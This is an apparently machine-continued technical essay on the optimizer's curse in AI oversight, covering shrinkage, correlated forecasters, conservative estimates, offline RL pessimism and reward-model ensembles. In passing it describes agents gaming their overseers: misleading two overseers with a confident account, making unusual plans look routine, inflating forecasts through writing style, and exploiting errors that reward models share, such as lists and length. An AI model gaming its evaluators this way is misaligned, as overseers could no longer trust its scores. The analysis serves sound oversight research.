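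In their setting, an organization has data from an old policy that assigned people to treatments at random, with known probabilities. It wants a better policy that will also pass a significance test on held-out data. The test uses inverse probability weighting, the method that Bansak and colleagues used for refugee matching. Its estimates get noisier the more the new policy differs from the old one, because fewer people in the data received the treatment that the new policy would give them.

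Bastani and colleagues therefore optimize two quantities, the expected improvement and the expected z-score, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of its estimate. They find the policies for which neither can rise without the other falling.

Suppose the old policy treated half of the people at random, and the treatment helps two equally large groups by the same amount, but each person in the second group adds four times as much variance to the estimate. Treating everyone gives the largest expected improvement, but treating everyone in the first group and only 62.5% of the second gives the highest expected z-score. Compared with treating everyone, this reduces the expected improvement by 37.5% and raises the expected z-score by 25%.

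The policy with the highest z-score makes a smaller change that is easier to confirm. This is useful if the organization will adopt only changes it can verify, but the policy may give up some real benefit. The approach also doesn't transfer directly to approval rewards, because its test uses actual outcomes. An overseer could use a similar test after training to decide whether to deploy an agent, but including the result in the reward would again allow the kind of reward hacking that MONA prevents.

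### Forecasters with the same blind spot

Hu and Tang could draw fresh items with known answers, but an overseer who has to judge a plan before anyone carries it out can only ask another forecaster, who may make the same mistakes as the first.

Suppose A's and B's errors for the same action are jointly normal, with equal standard deviations and a correlation of ρ. B's expected error for the action that A selects is then ρ times A's expected error, so checking removes only a fraction 1 − ρ of the disappointment. In the migration model, A's highest forecast averages 72 for a step worth 66. B's forecast for that step averages 69 if ρ = 0.5 and 71.4 if ρ = 0.9. With the higher correlation, the overseers seem to agree that the step is excellent.

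Close agreement between the two forecasts doesn't show whether A is accurate or B shares A's errors, because the average gap between them is (1 − ρ) times the disappointment, which is small in both cases. A second overseer with the same training, or a second reward model fitted to the same ratings, may agree closely with the first without providing much evidence that either is right. More data wouldn't help if both forecasters fit the same unsuitable rule to it, like the straight line in the server-load example.

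Deep Double Q-learning shows the same dependence in a trained system. The agent overestimated more when the two sets of estimates shared more of the network. Some later algorithms take the smaller of two estimates instead of using one to check the other, but the smaller estimate is still too high when both are too high.

An agent can also lead both overseers into the same error. If both read its confident account of the backups, both may overrate the plan, even if their errors are otherwise independent. The second overseer should therefore examine the databases and the proposed commands without reading the agent's description of them. This takes more work than getting a second opinion on the same text, but it removes one obvious reason for the two forecasts to share an error.

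## Shrinking forecasts toward a prior

An overseer who can't find an independent second forecaster can still correct a forecast using what they know about actions in general. If the steps an agent proposes are usually worth about 60, a forecast of 70 is more likely to be too high than too low. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting for this before choosing. The overseer describes the likely true values with a prior, a probability distribution that applies before anyone has scored the action. They then apply what statisticians call shrinkage, moving each forecast toward the prior's mean, and moving it further when the forecast is less reliable.

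### The correction for one forecast

Suppose an action's true value μ has a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the forecast V equals μ plus a normal error with standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given the forecast is proportional to

exp(−(μ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(V − μ)²/2σ²)

The combined exponent is quadratic in μ, so this is another normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. At the peak, (μ − m)/τ² equals (V − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives the corrected forecast:

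m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V − m)

The fraction is the weight on the forecast. It is 1 when the overseer makes no errors, and 0 when the actions all have the same true value.

In the data migration, m is 60 and the weight is one half, so the forecasts of 64, 59 and 70 become 62, 59.5 and 65. Copying the largest table at once still ranks first, but its forecast is now 9 points too high instead of 14. The remaining standard deviation, τσ/√(τ² + σ²), is about 7 points for each step. Given these forecasts, the rehearsal had a 38% chance of being better than copying at once, and it did turn out to be better.

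### Why the corrected winner doesn't disappoint on average

Smith and Winkler proved that choosing the action with the highest corrected forecast gives an expected disappointment of zero, if the prior and the error model are right. A blog post, *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), sets out the proof in a few steps. Write μ̂_i for the mean of μ_i given all the forecasts, V, and let k be the action with the highest μ̂. Anyone who knows the forecasts also knows which action is k, so the expected true value of k given the forecasts is simply μ̂_k. Averaging over all the forecasts the overseer might make gives

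E[μ_k − μ̂_k] = E[E[μ_k | V] − μ̂_k] = 0

None of this requires normal distributions, independent errors or equally reliable forecasts. The post also shows that this rule chooses actions at least as good on average as those with the highest raw forecasts, which Smith and Winkler didn't address explicitly. If action j has the highest raw forecast and action k has the highest corrected forecast, then E[μ_k] − E[μ_j] = E[μ̂_k − μ̂_j], which can't be negative because μ̂_k is at least as high as μ̂_j. By the same argument, this rule does at least as well on average as any other rule that uses only these forecasts.

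The optimizer's curse theorem doesn't apply to corrected forecasts because they aren't unbiased in the sense it requires. If the overseer scored a step worth 80 many times, the corrected forecasts would average only 70. Their errors instead average zero over all the steps that receive the same forecasts. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) quotes Smith and Winkler as preferring this second average because the person choosing knows the forecasts but not the true values.

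The proof also doesn't depend on k having the highest corrected forecast, so it would work equally well for the lowest or for one picked at random. A Bayesian with the right prior therefore makes the same correction to a forecast of 70 whether it was the only forecast or the highest of a thousand. The statistician Philip Dawid discussed this as a paradox in 1994, because without a correction the disappointment grows with the number of actions.

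The overseer doesn't need to count the actions to correct for their number, because the highest forecast tends to rise with more actions, and shrinkage lowers a higher forecast by more. In the migration model, the highest of three forecasts averages 72, and shrinkage lowers it by 6 points. The highest of a hundred averages about 95.5, and shrinkage lowers it by almost 18. In both cases, the reduction equals the expected disappointment.

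*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* raises a related puzzle. If the overseer's prior is very wide, the weight is close to 1 and the corrected forecasts are almost the same as the raw ones, yet only the corrected forecasts are supposed to be free of disappointment. If the true values really are that spread out, errors rarely change which action comes first, so the raw forecasts have little disappointment to remove. With three actions and σ = 10, the uncorrected disappointment is 6 points when τ is 10 and 0.8 when τ is 100.

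But if the overseer assumes τ = 100 out of uncertainty and the real figure is 10, the correction removes only about 0.1 of the 6 points. The post suggests that this is usually the case, because people's priors tend to be wider than the real spread of values.

### When the correction changes the choice

The ranking can change when some forecasts are more reliable than others. Take a prior with mean 0 and τ = 1, and two actions:

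| Forecast | Error σ | Weight | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The first action is the better choice, even though the second has a much higher forecast. The second would need a forecast above 8 to be the better choice. It still has a 27% chance of actually being better, so an overseer who applies the correction will sometimes pass over an excellent action.

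Shrinkage largely fixes the problem in the earlier example, where ten familiar actions were worth 1, ten unfamiliar ones were worth 0, and an unfamiliar action had the highest raw forecast 63% of the time. Across all twenty actions, the true values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Using these as m and τ gives familiar forecasts (σ = 0.2) a weight of 0.86 and unfamiliar ones (σ = 1) a weight of 0.2. An unfamiliar action then has the highest shrunken forecast well under 1% of the time. The overseer needs to know that forecasts for familiar actions are more reliable, but not that those actions are better. The rule works here even though the true values aren't normally distributed.

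If every forecast has the same σ and the same prior, the corrected forecast is an increasing linear function of the raw one, so the ranking stays the same. Best-of-n then selects the same action, and only its forecast value changes.

That can still matter if the agent has an alternative of known value. Suppose again that handing the migration over to the company's staff is worth 69 points. The corrected forecast for copying at once is 65, so the agent should hand it over. An agent that carries on only when the highest corrected forecast exceeds 69 does so about 27% of the time and gains about 1 point on average compared with always handing over. This is roughly as good as asking the independent second overseer, if the first overseer knows m, τ and σ.

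Shrinkage also reduces the weight of approval relative to immediate reward. Suppose one step brings 4 points of immediate reward, and another brings none but has a forecast 6 points higher. Without shrinkage, the second step's total is 2 points higher. If the forecasts are given a weight of one half, they differ by only 3 points, and the first step's total is 1 point higher.

When training uses no immediate rewards, shrinking all forecasts equally weakens the agent's preferences without changing their order. A policy trained with a penalty of strength β favors actions in proportion to exp(V/β), where V is the forecast value, so halving every difference between forecasts has the same effect as doubling β.

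With heavy-tailed errors, the right correction can change the ranking even if all the forecasts are equally reliable. As in the earlier example, the next table uses standard normal true values and Student t errors with σ = 1.

| Forecast | Corrected as if errors were normal | Correct expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |

An overseer who knows the shape of the error distribution should prefer an action with a forecast of 3 to one with a forecast of 5, because a forecast of 5 is probably a mistake. The simple rule corrects a forecast of 3 almost perfectly, but its corrected value for a forecast of 5 is two and a half times what it should be. Knowing σ isn't enough to correct the highest forecasts, which are the ones selection picks.

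An agent trained on corrected forecasts can also raise its reward in a new way, by making an unusual plan look routine. The overseer then treats the plan's high forecast as more reliable and shrinks it less.

### Estimating the two spreads

An overseer can estimate σ by rating the same step twice. If the overseer scores a step at 70 in the afternoon and 55 the next morning, half the squared difference, 112.5, estimates the variance of a single rating, so σ is about 10.6. One pair is too little to rely on, but the overseer can average the variance estimates from many steps. This method measures only the noise that varies between ratings, so if the overseer makes the same mistake both times, the estimate of σ is too low. A fixed reward model usually gives the same score each time, so the method would estimate its σ as zero even if its scores were wrong.

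Once the overseer has estimated σ, it can estimate τ from the spread of the forecasts, because their variance is τ² + σ². If the variance of many past forecasts is 200 and σ² is 100, then τ² is about 100. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, because the prior comes from the same kind of data it will be used to correct.

Estimating τ² this way works badly with only a few forecasts. The three from the migration have a variance of 30, which is less than the error variance of 100, so subtraction gives a negative number. The usual practice is to replace it with zero, which shrinks all three forecasts to their average, 64.3. The overseer would then conclude that the steps are equally good, although their true values range from 56 to 68. Even if τ and σ are both 10, the estimate is negative 39% of the time with three forecasts, compared with about 1% of the time with thirty.

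There is a related method that doesn't assume a prior at all. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein found that shrinking several normal estimates toward a fixed point gives a lower expected total squared error than leaving them alone, whatever the true values are, as long as there are at least three of them and their errors are independent with the same known variance. A version that shrinks toward the average of the estimates needs at least four. Its weight for n forecasts is

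1 − (n − 3)σ² / Σ(V_i − V̄)²

where V̄ is their average. For three forecasts, the weight is 1, meaning no shrinkage, while subtracting variances led to complete shrinkage. The forecasts from one small decision clearly can't settle how far to shrink them.

The James–Stein guarantee partly addresses the objection that the prior might be wrong. But it covers only the total error over all the actions, so the forecast for the best one can still get worse. If one action is far better than the others, shrinking its forecast toward their average makes it too low.

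A hierarchical model works better for decisions with few options. The overseer gives m and τ their own priors instead of fixing them, and averages over the plausible values. Smith and Winkler's version shrinks forecasts toward a point between the overall prior mean and the average of the current forecasts. For the migration, this point is between 60 and 64.3, because three fairly high forecasts are some evidence that this job is easier than usual.

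The statistician Andrew Gelman discusses the same approach in a blog post called *The optimizer's curse* (July 2026). In 2007, he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu published a paper on decision trees in which a person faces one of many situations, each with two options to choose from. They wanted to estimate the value of the whole tree, assuming the person always takes the option with the higher estimate. An overseer who wants to know how well an agent will do across many tasks has a similar problem.

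Averaging over more situations doesn't reduce the bias. If the two options in each situation are equally good and σ is 10, the higher estimate is 5.6 points too high on average, whether there is one situation or a thousand. Gelman and his coauthors compared two remedies in simulations. A hierarchical model uses all the situations together to estimate how much the options really differ. The parametric bootstrap simulates new estimates from a fitted model, repeats the choices with them, and measures how much the chosen options' simulated estimates exceed their values in the fitted model.

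Gelman stresses that the estimate of the tree's value is wrong, but the optimizer's decisions aren't necessarily bad. This fits the case of equal σ, where shrinkage doesn't change the ranking. He adds that Smith and Winkler looked at options with different levels of uncertainty, where the correction can improve the decisions too.

### Shrinkage in randomized experiments

An organization that tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best average result has the same problem, but it usually has better information about its errors. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares methods for correcting the estimate for the winning treatment. Its main simulations divided 20 to 100 participants between two treatments, with 20,000 runs of each setup.

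Disappointment is the selected treatment's estimated value minus its true value. It always equals the sum of two other quantities: the same estimate minus the best treatment's true value, and regret, which is the best treatment's true value minus the selected treatment's. A method that makes the estimate accurate on average for the selected treatment will therefore make it too low on average for the best treatment, unless the experiment always selects the best one.

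The main alternatives to shrinkage were cross-fitting and the bootstrap. Cross-fitting selects a treatment using half of the data and estimates its value from the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the data to see how much selection inflates the estimate. The next table shows which methods did best. Its first two results columns are for estimates of the selected treatment's value. The difference between treatments is in standard deviations of individual outcomes.

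| True difference between treatments | Smallest bias | Smallest mean squared error | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage or bootstrap | No regret possible |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage or no correction | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction |
| Simulated website tests | Cross-fitting | Shrinkage | No correction |

For equally good treatments, the researchers recommend shrinkage in their summary table for the smallest squared error, but favor the bootstrap in their text. The last row comes from simulations of tests on Optimizely, a platform for comparing versions of a website. Each simulated test had 5,700 visitors and 2 to 10 versions, 82% of which had no effect. Shrinkage had the smallest squared error with few versions, but the bootstrap overtook it as the number of versions grew.

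Shrinkage has more bias than cross-fitting when the treatments are equal because it estimates τ from the results. With two equally good treatments, the formula that Berman and colleagues use gives τ = 0 about 68% of the time, and the corrected estimate is then the average of the two treatments' results. The rest of the time, chance makes the treatments look different enough that the estimated τ is above zero, and some of the inflation stays. If the researchers know the standard error of each treatment's average, the bias is 0.18 standard errors, compared with 0.56 without a correction. Cross-fitting removes the bias but gives noisier estimates.

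None of the corrections led to better choices than picking the highest raw estimate. Methods that choose using only half the data can do much worse. If two treatments differ by half a standard deviation and 50 people receive each, an experimenter using all the data picks the worse treatment 0.6% of the time. Using half the data raises this to 3.9%, which makes the average regret about six times as large.

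Shrinkage had little chance to improve choices in the simulations, though. Shrinking two estimates toward their average can't reverse their order, however unreliable one of them is, because the higher one stays above the average and the lower one stays below. With more treatments, the order can change if some estimates are less reliable than others, but Berman and colleagues gave each treatment the same number of participants, so the estimates were about equally reliable. An overseer who scores both routine and unfamiliar plans has more to gain from shrinkage. For choices among similar actions, the results suggest using the raw forecasts to choose and correcting the chosen action's forecast only if someone will rely on its value.

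### Where the prior comes from

In 2011, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that donors shouldn't take a very high estimate of a charity's impact literally if it rests on weak evidence. He treated the estimate as a noisy measurement and combined it with a prior for how much good a charity typically does. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* includes a hypothetical example of this kind of skepticism, in which Karnofsky receives a complex analysis that gives a project to reduce risks from AI an astronomical expected value.

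His argument is especially strong if the error grows with the estimate. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and τ = 1, and σ equals the forecast V. The corrected forecast is then V/(1 + V²), so a forecast of 1 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.4, and 10 becomes about 0.1. Past a certain point, a donor should expect less from a more impressive claim unless the evidence for it is also better.

But this conclusion depends on the normal prior. With τ = 1, that prior makes it almost impossible for a charity to be ten times as far above the average as a typical good one. If a few charities are a thousand times better than the rest, the prior should have a heavy tail, and high estimates should be shrunk much less. A donor can learn a lot from past charities about the middle of the distribution, but little about the tail.

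Christian Smith, a former GiveWell research analyst, thinks this sort of problem is common. In *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), he agrees that the curse should worry anyone comparing charities under poorly understood uncertainty. But he argues that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic, and that it's a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities. A "wrong-way reduction" replaces a messy problem with a tidier one that is no easier to solve. Here, the remedy replaces the problem of how to choose when you know very little with the problem of finding the right prior.

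Ben-Haim also asks where the distributions should come from, and suggests a method that doesn't need them. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value, then picks the action whose forecast could be too high by the largest multiple of its typical error before the action's actual value fell below that minimum. With a minimum of 0, the forecast of 2 could be off by 4 times its typical error of 0.5, and the forecast of 5 by 2.5 times its typical error of 2, so the method picks the first action. The actions tie at a minimum of 1, and the method picks the second at 1.5. This avoids the prior, but the choice depends on the minimum, and the decision maker still needs to know how unreliable each forecast is.

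Taking forecasts at face value, without choosing a prior, gives the same result as assuming that τ is infinite, which is almost certainly wrong. A rough prior can therefore be an improvement, depending on how rough it is. Suppose the overseer in the migration model assumes that τ is 10 and is right about everything else. The next table shows the expected disappointment for the best of three forecasts at different true values of τ.

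| Real τ | Disappointment without correction | Disappointment after correcting with τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 3.8 | −5.7 |

If the actions differ less than the overseer thinks, the correction removes too little but still helps. If they differ twice as much as the overseer thinks, the corrected forecast is too low by 5.7 points, which is worse than the original overestimate of 3.8. The agent picks the same step in every row, since σ is the same for all three, but in the last row it would hand over jobs that it should finish.

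With unequal errors, a wrong prior can also lead to the wrong action. For the forecasts of 2 and 5, the two corrected values are equal when τ is 1.5. If τ is 1, the first action is better by 0.6, but if τ is 3, the second is better by 1.5. The less reliable forecast should get the larger discount in both cases, as Karnofsky's argument implies, but the discount should reverse the choice only if τ is 1. Someone with no record of similar actions would struggle to tell which case applied.

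For routine work, an overseer of an AI agent is in a better position than a donor. They may score thousands of similar steps, so they can estimate both spreads and check some of the results afterwards. Christian Smith's objection is stronger for kinds of plans that nobody has tried, which also have the noisiest forecasts.

Training can make a good prior out of date, because it changes what the agent proposes. Suppose the agent learns a style of writing that raises every forecast by 15 points while the true values still average 60. The forecasts now average 75, and an overseer using empirical Bayes takes this as the prior mean. With a weight of one half, the overseer corrects a forecast of 85 to 80. The overseer should instead subtract the 15 points and then shrink the remaining 70 toward 60, which gives 65. The overseer can't detect the mistake from the forecasts alone, since their spread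 hasn't changed. To find it, the overseer would have to compare some forecasts with actual outcomes, or have someone score the plans without reading the agent's account.

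## Ensembles and conservative estimates

For a plan that nobody has tried, an overseer may have neither a good prior nor an independent second forecaster, but may still be able to collect several partly independent forecasts. An ensemble is a group of forecasters that score the same actions, such as five people or five reward models trained from different random starting points. The overseer can average the forecasts to reduce the error, and can also lower the scores of the actions the forecasters disagree about most.

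### Averaging forecasts that share errors

Suppose each of k forecasters is unbiased with an error standard deviation of σ, and any two forecasters' errors for the same action have a correlation of ρ. Each error then has a part that all the forecasters share, with variance ρσ², and an individual part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the individual part by k, so the error of the average has variance

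σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The table gives its standard deviation as a percentage of σ.

| Number of forecasters k | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 87% | 97% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% | 96% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 71% | 95% |

When ρ is 0.5, adding more forecasters can't bring the error below 71% of σ, which is the error two independent forecasters would give.

In the model of the data migration, where σ and τ are both 10 points, an agent that follows one overseer's forecasts chooses a step worth 66.0 on average. Averaging five forecasts raises this to 67.7 if the errors are independent, but only to 66.7 if their correlation ρ is 0.5. With that correlation, the chosen step's forecast is still about 4 points too high.

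Disagreement among the forecasters shows only their individual errors, because a shared error moves all their forecasts together. The variance among the forecasts for one action averages σ²(1 − ρ). With σ = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the forecasts spread out by about 7 points, and a shared error of about the same size does not show up in that spread. An overseer who assumed the five forecasters were independent would estimate the error of their average at about 3.2 points, when it is actually 7.7.

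Disagreement between ensemble members can still show which actions are harder to forecast, as long as the members' shared errors tend to be large where their individual errors are large. Lowering scores more for actions with more disagreement relies on this assumption.

### Scoring below the average

Suppose five overseers score two of the migration steps. The first forecast in each row is the original overseer's.

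| Step | Forecasts | Mean | Standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearse on a copy | 64, 67, 66, 70, 63 | 66 | 2.4 | 63 |
| Copy the largest table at once | 70, 80, 52, 76, 62 | 68 | 10.0 | 52 |

By the mean, copying at once is still the better step, although it is really worth 56 and the rehearsal 68. A conservative estimate is a forecast that the overseer deliberately sets below the central one, by more when the uncertainty is greater. There are several ways to do this:

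- The minimum rule uses the lowest forecast in the ensemble, so the rehearsal wins by 63 to 52.
- A variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance of the forecasts from their mean. With λ = 0.1, the rehearsal wins by 65.4 to 57.9, but with λ below about 0.02 it loses. The right λ depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score quadruples the variance.
- A lower confidence bound is a value that the true value exceeds with some chosen probability. If the errors are normal with a known σ, the true value is above V − 1.64σ for 95% of forecasts of any one action.

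### A limit on regret

Let L_i be the conservative estimate for action i, and suppose that no estimate is above the true value. The agent takes the action k with the highest L, and j is the best action. Then

μ_k ≥ L_k ≥ L_j

The agent's regret, μ_j − μ_k, is therefore at most μ_j − L_j, the amount by which the best action's estimate is too low. Suppose also that the overseer can give a margin Γ_i for each action such that the forecast V_i is always within Γ_i of μ_i. If L_i = V_i − Γ_i, the best action's estimate is at least μ_j − 2Γ_j, so the regret is at most 2Γ_j.

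An agent that takes the action g with the highest raw forecast doesn't have this protection. The same margins give

μ_g ≥ V_g − Γ_g ≥ V_j − Γ_g ≥ μ_j − Γ_j − Γ_g

and the regret can be as large as Γ_j + Γ_g. The extra term is the uncertainty about the action the agent chose, so one badly overrated action anywhere among the candidates can mislead the agent. With conservative estimates, only the uncertainty about the best action enters the limit.

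If the margins are 5 points each for the rehearsal and the comparison script and 15 for copying at once, subtracting them from the original forecasts of 64, 59 and 70 gives lower bounds of 59, 54 and 55. The agent chooses the rehearsal, which is the best step, and its regret was guaranteed to be at most 10. If it used the raw forecasts, it would copy at once and lose 12 points, which is within the guaranteed limit of 20 for choosing this way.

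The guarantee requires every margin to hold at once. With three actions and normal errors of σ = 10, each margin must be about 24 points for this to have a 95% chance. The limit on regret is then 48 points, while an agent using raw forecasts in this model has an average regret of 2.5. Subtracting 24 from every forecast also doesn't change their ranking. The guarantee is useful mainly when some forecasts are much more reliable than others.

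The minimum of several forecasts avoids overrating an action only if at least one forecaster doesn't overrate it. If each of five forecasters overrates a given action half the time, all five overrate it one time in 32 when their errors are independent, and one time in 6 when their errors are normal with a correlation of 0.5. An agent that searches through many actions will tend to find the ones that all five overrate.

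### Safe estimates and accurate ones

A shrunken forecast is meant to be accurate, whereas a lower bound is meant to be safe and so is nearly always too low. A lower bound needs no prior, but someone has to decide how far below the forecast to set it. The two actions in the shrinkage example have forecasts of 2 and 5, with errors of 0.5 and 2. The second action has the higher bound at 1σ below the forecast, the two tie at 2σ, and the first has the higher bound at 3σ.

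Earlier, an agent chose among ten familiar actions worth 1 and ten unfamiliar ones worth 0, and an unfamiliar action had the highest raw forecast 63% of the time. If the overseer subtracts 2σ from every forecast to get a lower bound, an unfamiliar action has the highest lower bound only about 2% of the time. But if there is only one unfamiliar action and it is worth 2, twice as much as any of the others, it has the highest raw forecast 75% of the time and the highest lower bound only 18% of the time. It would have to be worth about 2.9 to have the highest lower bound half the time.

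Lower bounds and shrinkage also lead to different decisions when the migration agent can hand the job over to staff for a known 69 points. Under shrinkage with the right prior, the agent should carry on if the highest forecast is above 78. A 95% lower bound raises that threshold to 85.4, so the agent carries on about 10% of the time instead of 27%. The average gain from having the choice falls from about 1 point to 0.7. An overseer might accept that loss if lost records would hurt the company more than the score reflects.

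In training, this caution can become permanent, because the agent stops proposing heavily penalized actions and the underrated ones among them stay untested. It may be better to use disagreement to decide which forecasts to examine more closely. Forecasts for copying at once range from 52 to 80, which suggests that the overseers know different things about the old database. They could share what they know and rescore the step before the agent receives any reward. MONA allows this because nobody has seen the outcome yet.

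### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

The guarantee above is a one-step version of a result about offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) begins with an agent that estimates each action's value by its average reward in the records. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the average has an error of about 0.1 for an action with 100 records and about 1 for an action with one record. An action may therefore have the highest average only because it has so few records. This is the optimizer's curse, which Jin, Yang and Wang call spurious correlation because the choice and the errors depend on the same data.

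Their remedy for tasks with several steps, pessimistic value iteration, works backward from the last step. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. Estimate the value of every action in every state from the records and the values already calculated for the next step.
2. Subtract a margin Γ that, with high probability, is at least as large as the error for every state and action at once.
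3. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and pass its value back to the step before.

Jin and colleagues prove that when the margins hold, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would follow, so poor records of bad actions do not weaken this guarantee. If the records cover the best path well, the shortfall decreases in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded episodes.

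The margin should reflect uncertainty about the average rather than chance variation in the outcomes. According to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a suitable margin combines the variability of outcomes, which more data can't reduce, with 1/n, where n is the number of records of the action. Migrations that begin with a rehearsal will fail 32% of the time however many records there are, but with enough records the rehearsal would carry almost no penalty.

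Algorithms that learn by trial add the same margins as a bonus for uncertain actions instead of subtracting them, because trying an overrated action soon corrects its estimate. An agent trained on approval is in this respect closer to the offline case, since the outcomes of its actions never correct the reward.

Conservative estimates work only if the margins are large enough. Jin and colleagues show how to calculate such margins when values are a linear function of known features. The earlier server-load example doesn't meet that condition. More records would have reduced the calculated margin toward zero, while the straight-line forecast at full capacity stayed almost 100 points too high.

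### The minimum of several value estimates

Algorithms that learn by trial and error also sometimes use conservative estimates, to stop overestimates from building up through bootstrapping. In an actor-critic algorithm, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that Double DQN's remedy didn't work in this setting. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller of their estimates. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) points out that this tends to produce underestimates, and describes a later variant that mixes the minimum with the average.

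Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, worked out how the bias changes with the number of estimates. Their algorithm keeps N estimates of each action's value, takes the minimum for each action, and then takes the highest of these minimums. Suppose the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, and M actions are equally good. Leaving out the discount factor, the average bias is ε(1 − 2t), where t is the product of m/(m + 1/N) for m from 1 to M. For ten actions, this gives:

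| Estimates per action N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias, as a multiple of ε | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −1 |

With four estimates, the downward bias from taking the minimum almost exactly cancels the upward bias from choosing the highest-valued action. The number needed depends on the problem. With two actions, for example, even two estimates overcorrect slightly. Real estimates also share errors, so taking the minimum corrects less than the formula predicts.

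Removing overestimation doesn't always help the agent. Lan and colleagues tested this in a task where an agent can go right and get nothing, or go left and choose among eight actions with very noisy rewards. When the noisy rewards averaged slightly above zero, going left was best, and ordinary Q-learning learned this fastest because its overestimates made it explore there. Double Q-learning underestimated the rewards so much that it settled on a worse policy. When the rewards averaged slightly below zero, all the methods learned to go right, and double Q-learning did so fastest. Whether underestimation helped or hurt therefore depended on the average reward on the left, which the agent couldn't know beforehand.

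### Ensembles of reward models

Early experiments with language models gave conflicting evidence about conservative estimates. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of people, to label pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and compared the mean of their scores, the minimum, and the mean with a variance penalty.

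In their main best-of-n test, the small reward models had 44 million parameters and chose among up to 12,500 answers. By the end of the search, the large model scored the answers chosen by each of the three rules about 30% higher than those chosen by a single small model, or about 75% higher when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, using the mean still led to worse answers once the search had gone far enough, but using the minimum or the variance penalty didn't.

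In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced this decline without stopping it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original policy stopped it with almost no loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as strong, and performance was worse. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximized their mean, but only about 20% when it maximized the penalized score. The policy trained on the mean had moved toward answers that some of the models overrated.

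These results are impressive, but the five reward models all started from the same pretrained model, and another model supplied the true scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data and also varied the pretraining. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each five times, giving 25 reward models per task. The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

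Eisenstein and colleagues tested reward models on summarizing Reddit posts, measuring how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original policy. For the largest of the three reward model sizes tested, the rate was 85.3% with a single model, 87.3% with the average of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with the average of five with different pretraining. Conservative rules added little. The mean usually did best or nearly so, and the minimum generally did worse, though conservative rules were slightly better with smaller models on the summarizing task. This may partly explain why these results conflict with those of Coste and colleagues, whose reward models were small and whose labels were often wrong.

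Taking the minimum also causes a technical problem when reward models are trained on comparisons. Such a model learns only which of two answers to a prompt is better, so adding the same number to all its scores for that prompt doesn't change how it ranks the answers. This shift is harmless if the model is used alone, but a minimum over several models would mostly follow whichever one happened to score low. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore trained their models to keep the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

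Even with different pretraining, the reward models shared some errors, and the policy learned to exploit them:

- In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training on the ensemble's average, about half of the policy's answers were.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the post.
- When the goal was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

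All five models gave these habits high scores, so disagreement among them did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for answers that are hard to classify but similar to the training data. On answers less like that data, the models may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers found more cases where training had made the answers worse when they used a general language model as the judge instead of the larger reward model, which had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble.

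Researchers have since built ensembles that need less computing power. *UMM-RM* (2025) mentions ensembles with several output layers on one shared network, and ensembles made with LoRA, which trains small additions to an existing model. However, members that share most of a network probably share more errors too.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

An ensemble's members may agree about an answer unlike anything they saw in training, so measuring unfamiliarity directly may work better. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this with a single reward model. The method reverses an idea from exploration, where an agent gets a bonus for reaching situations that a network can't yet predict.

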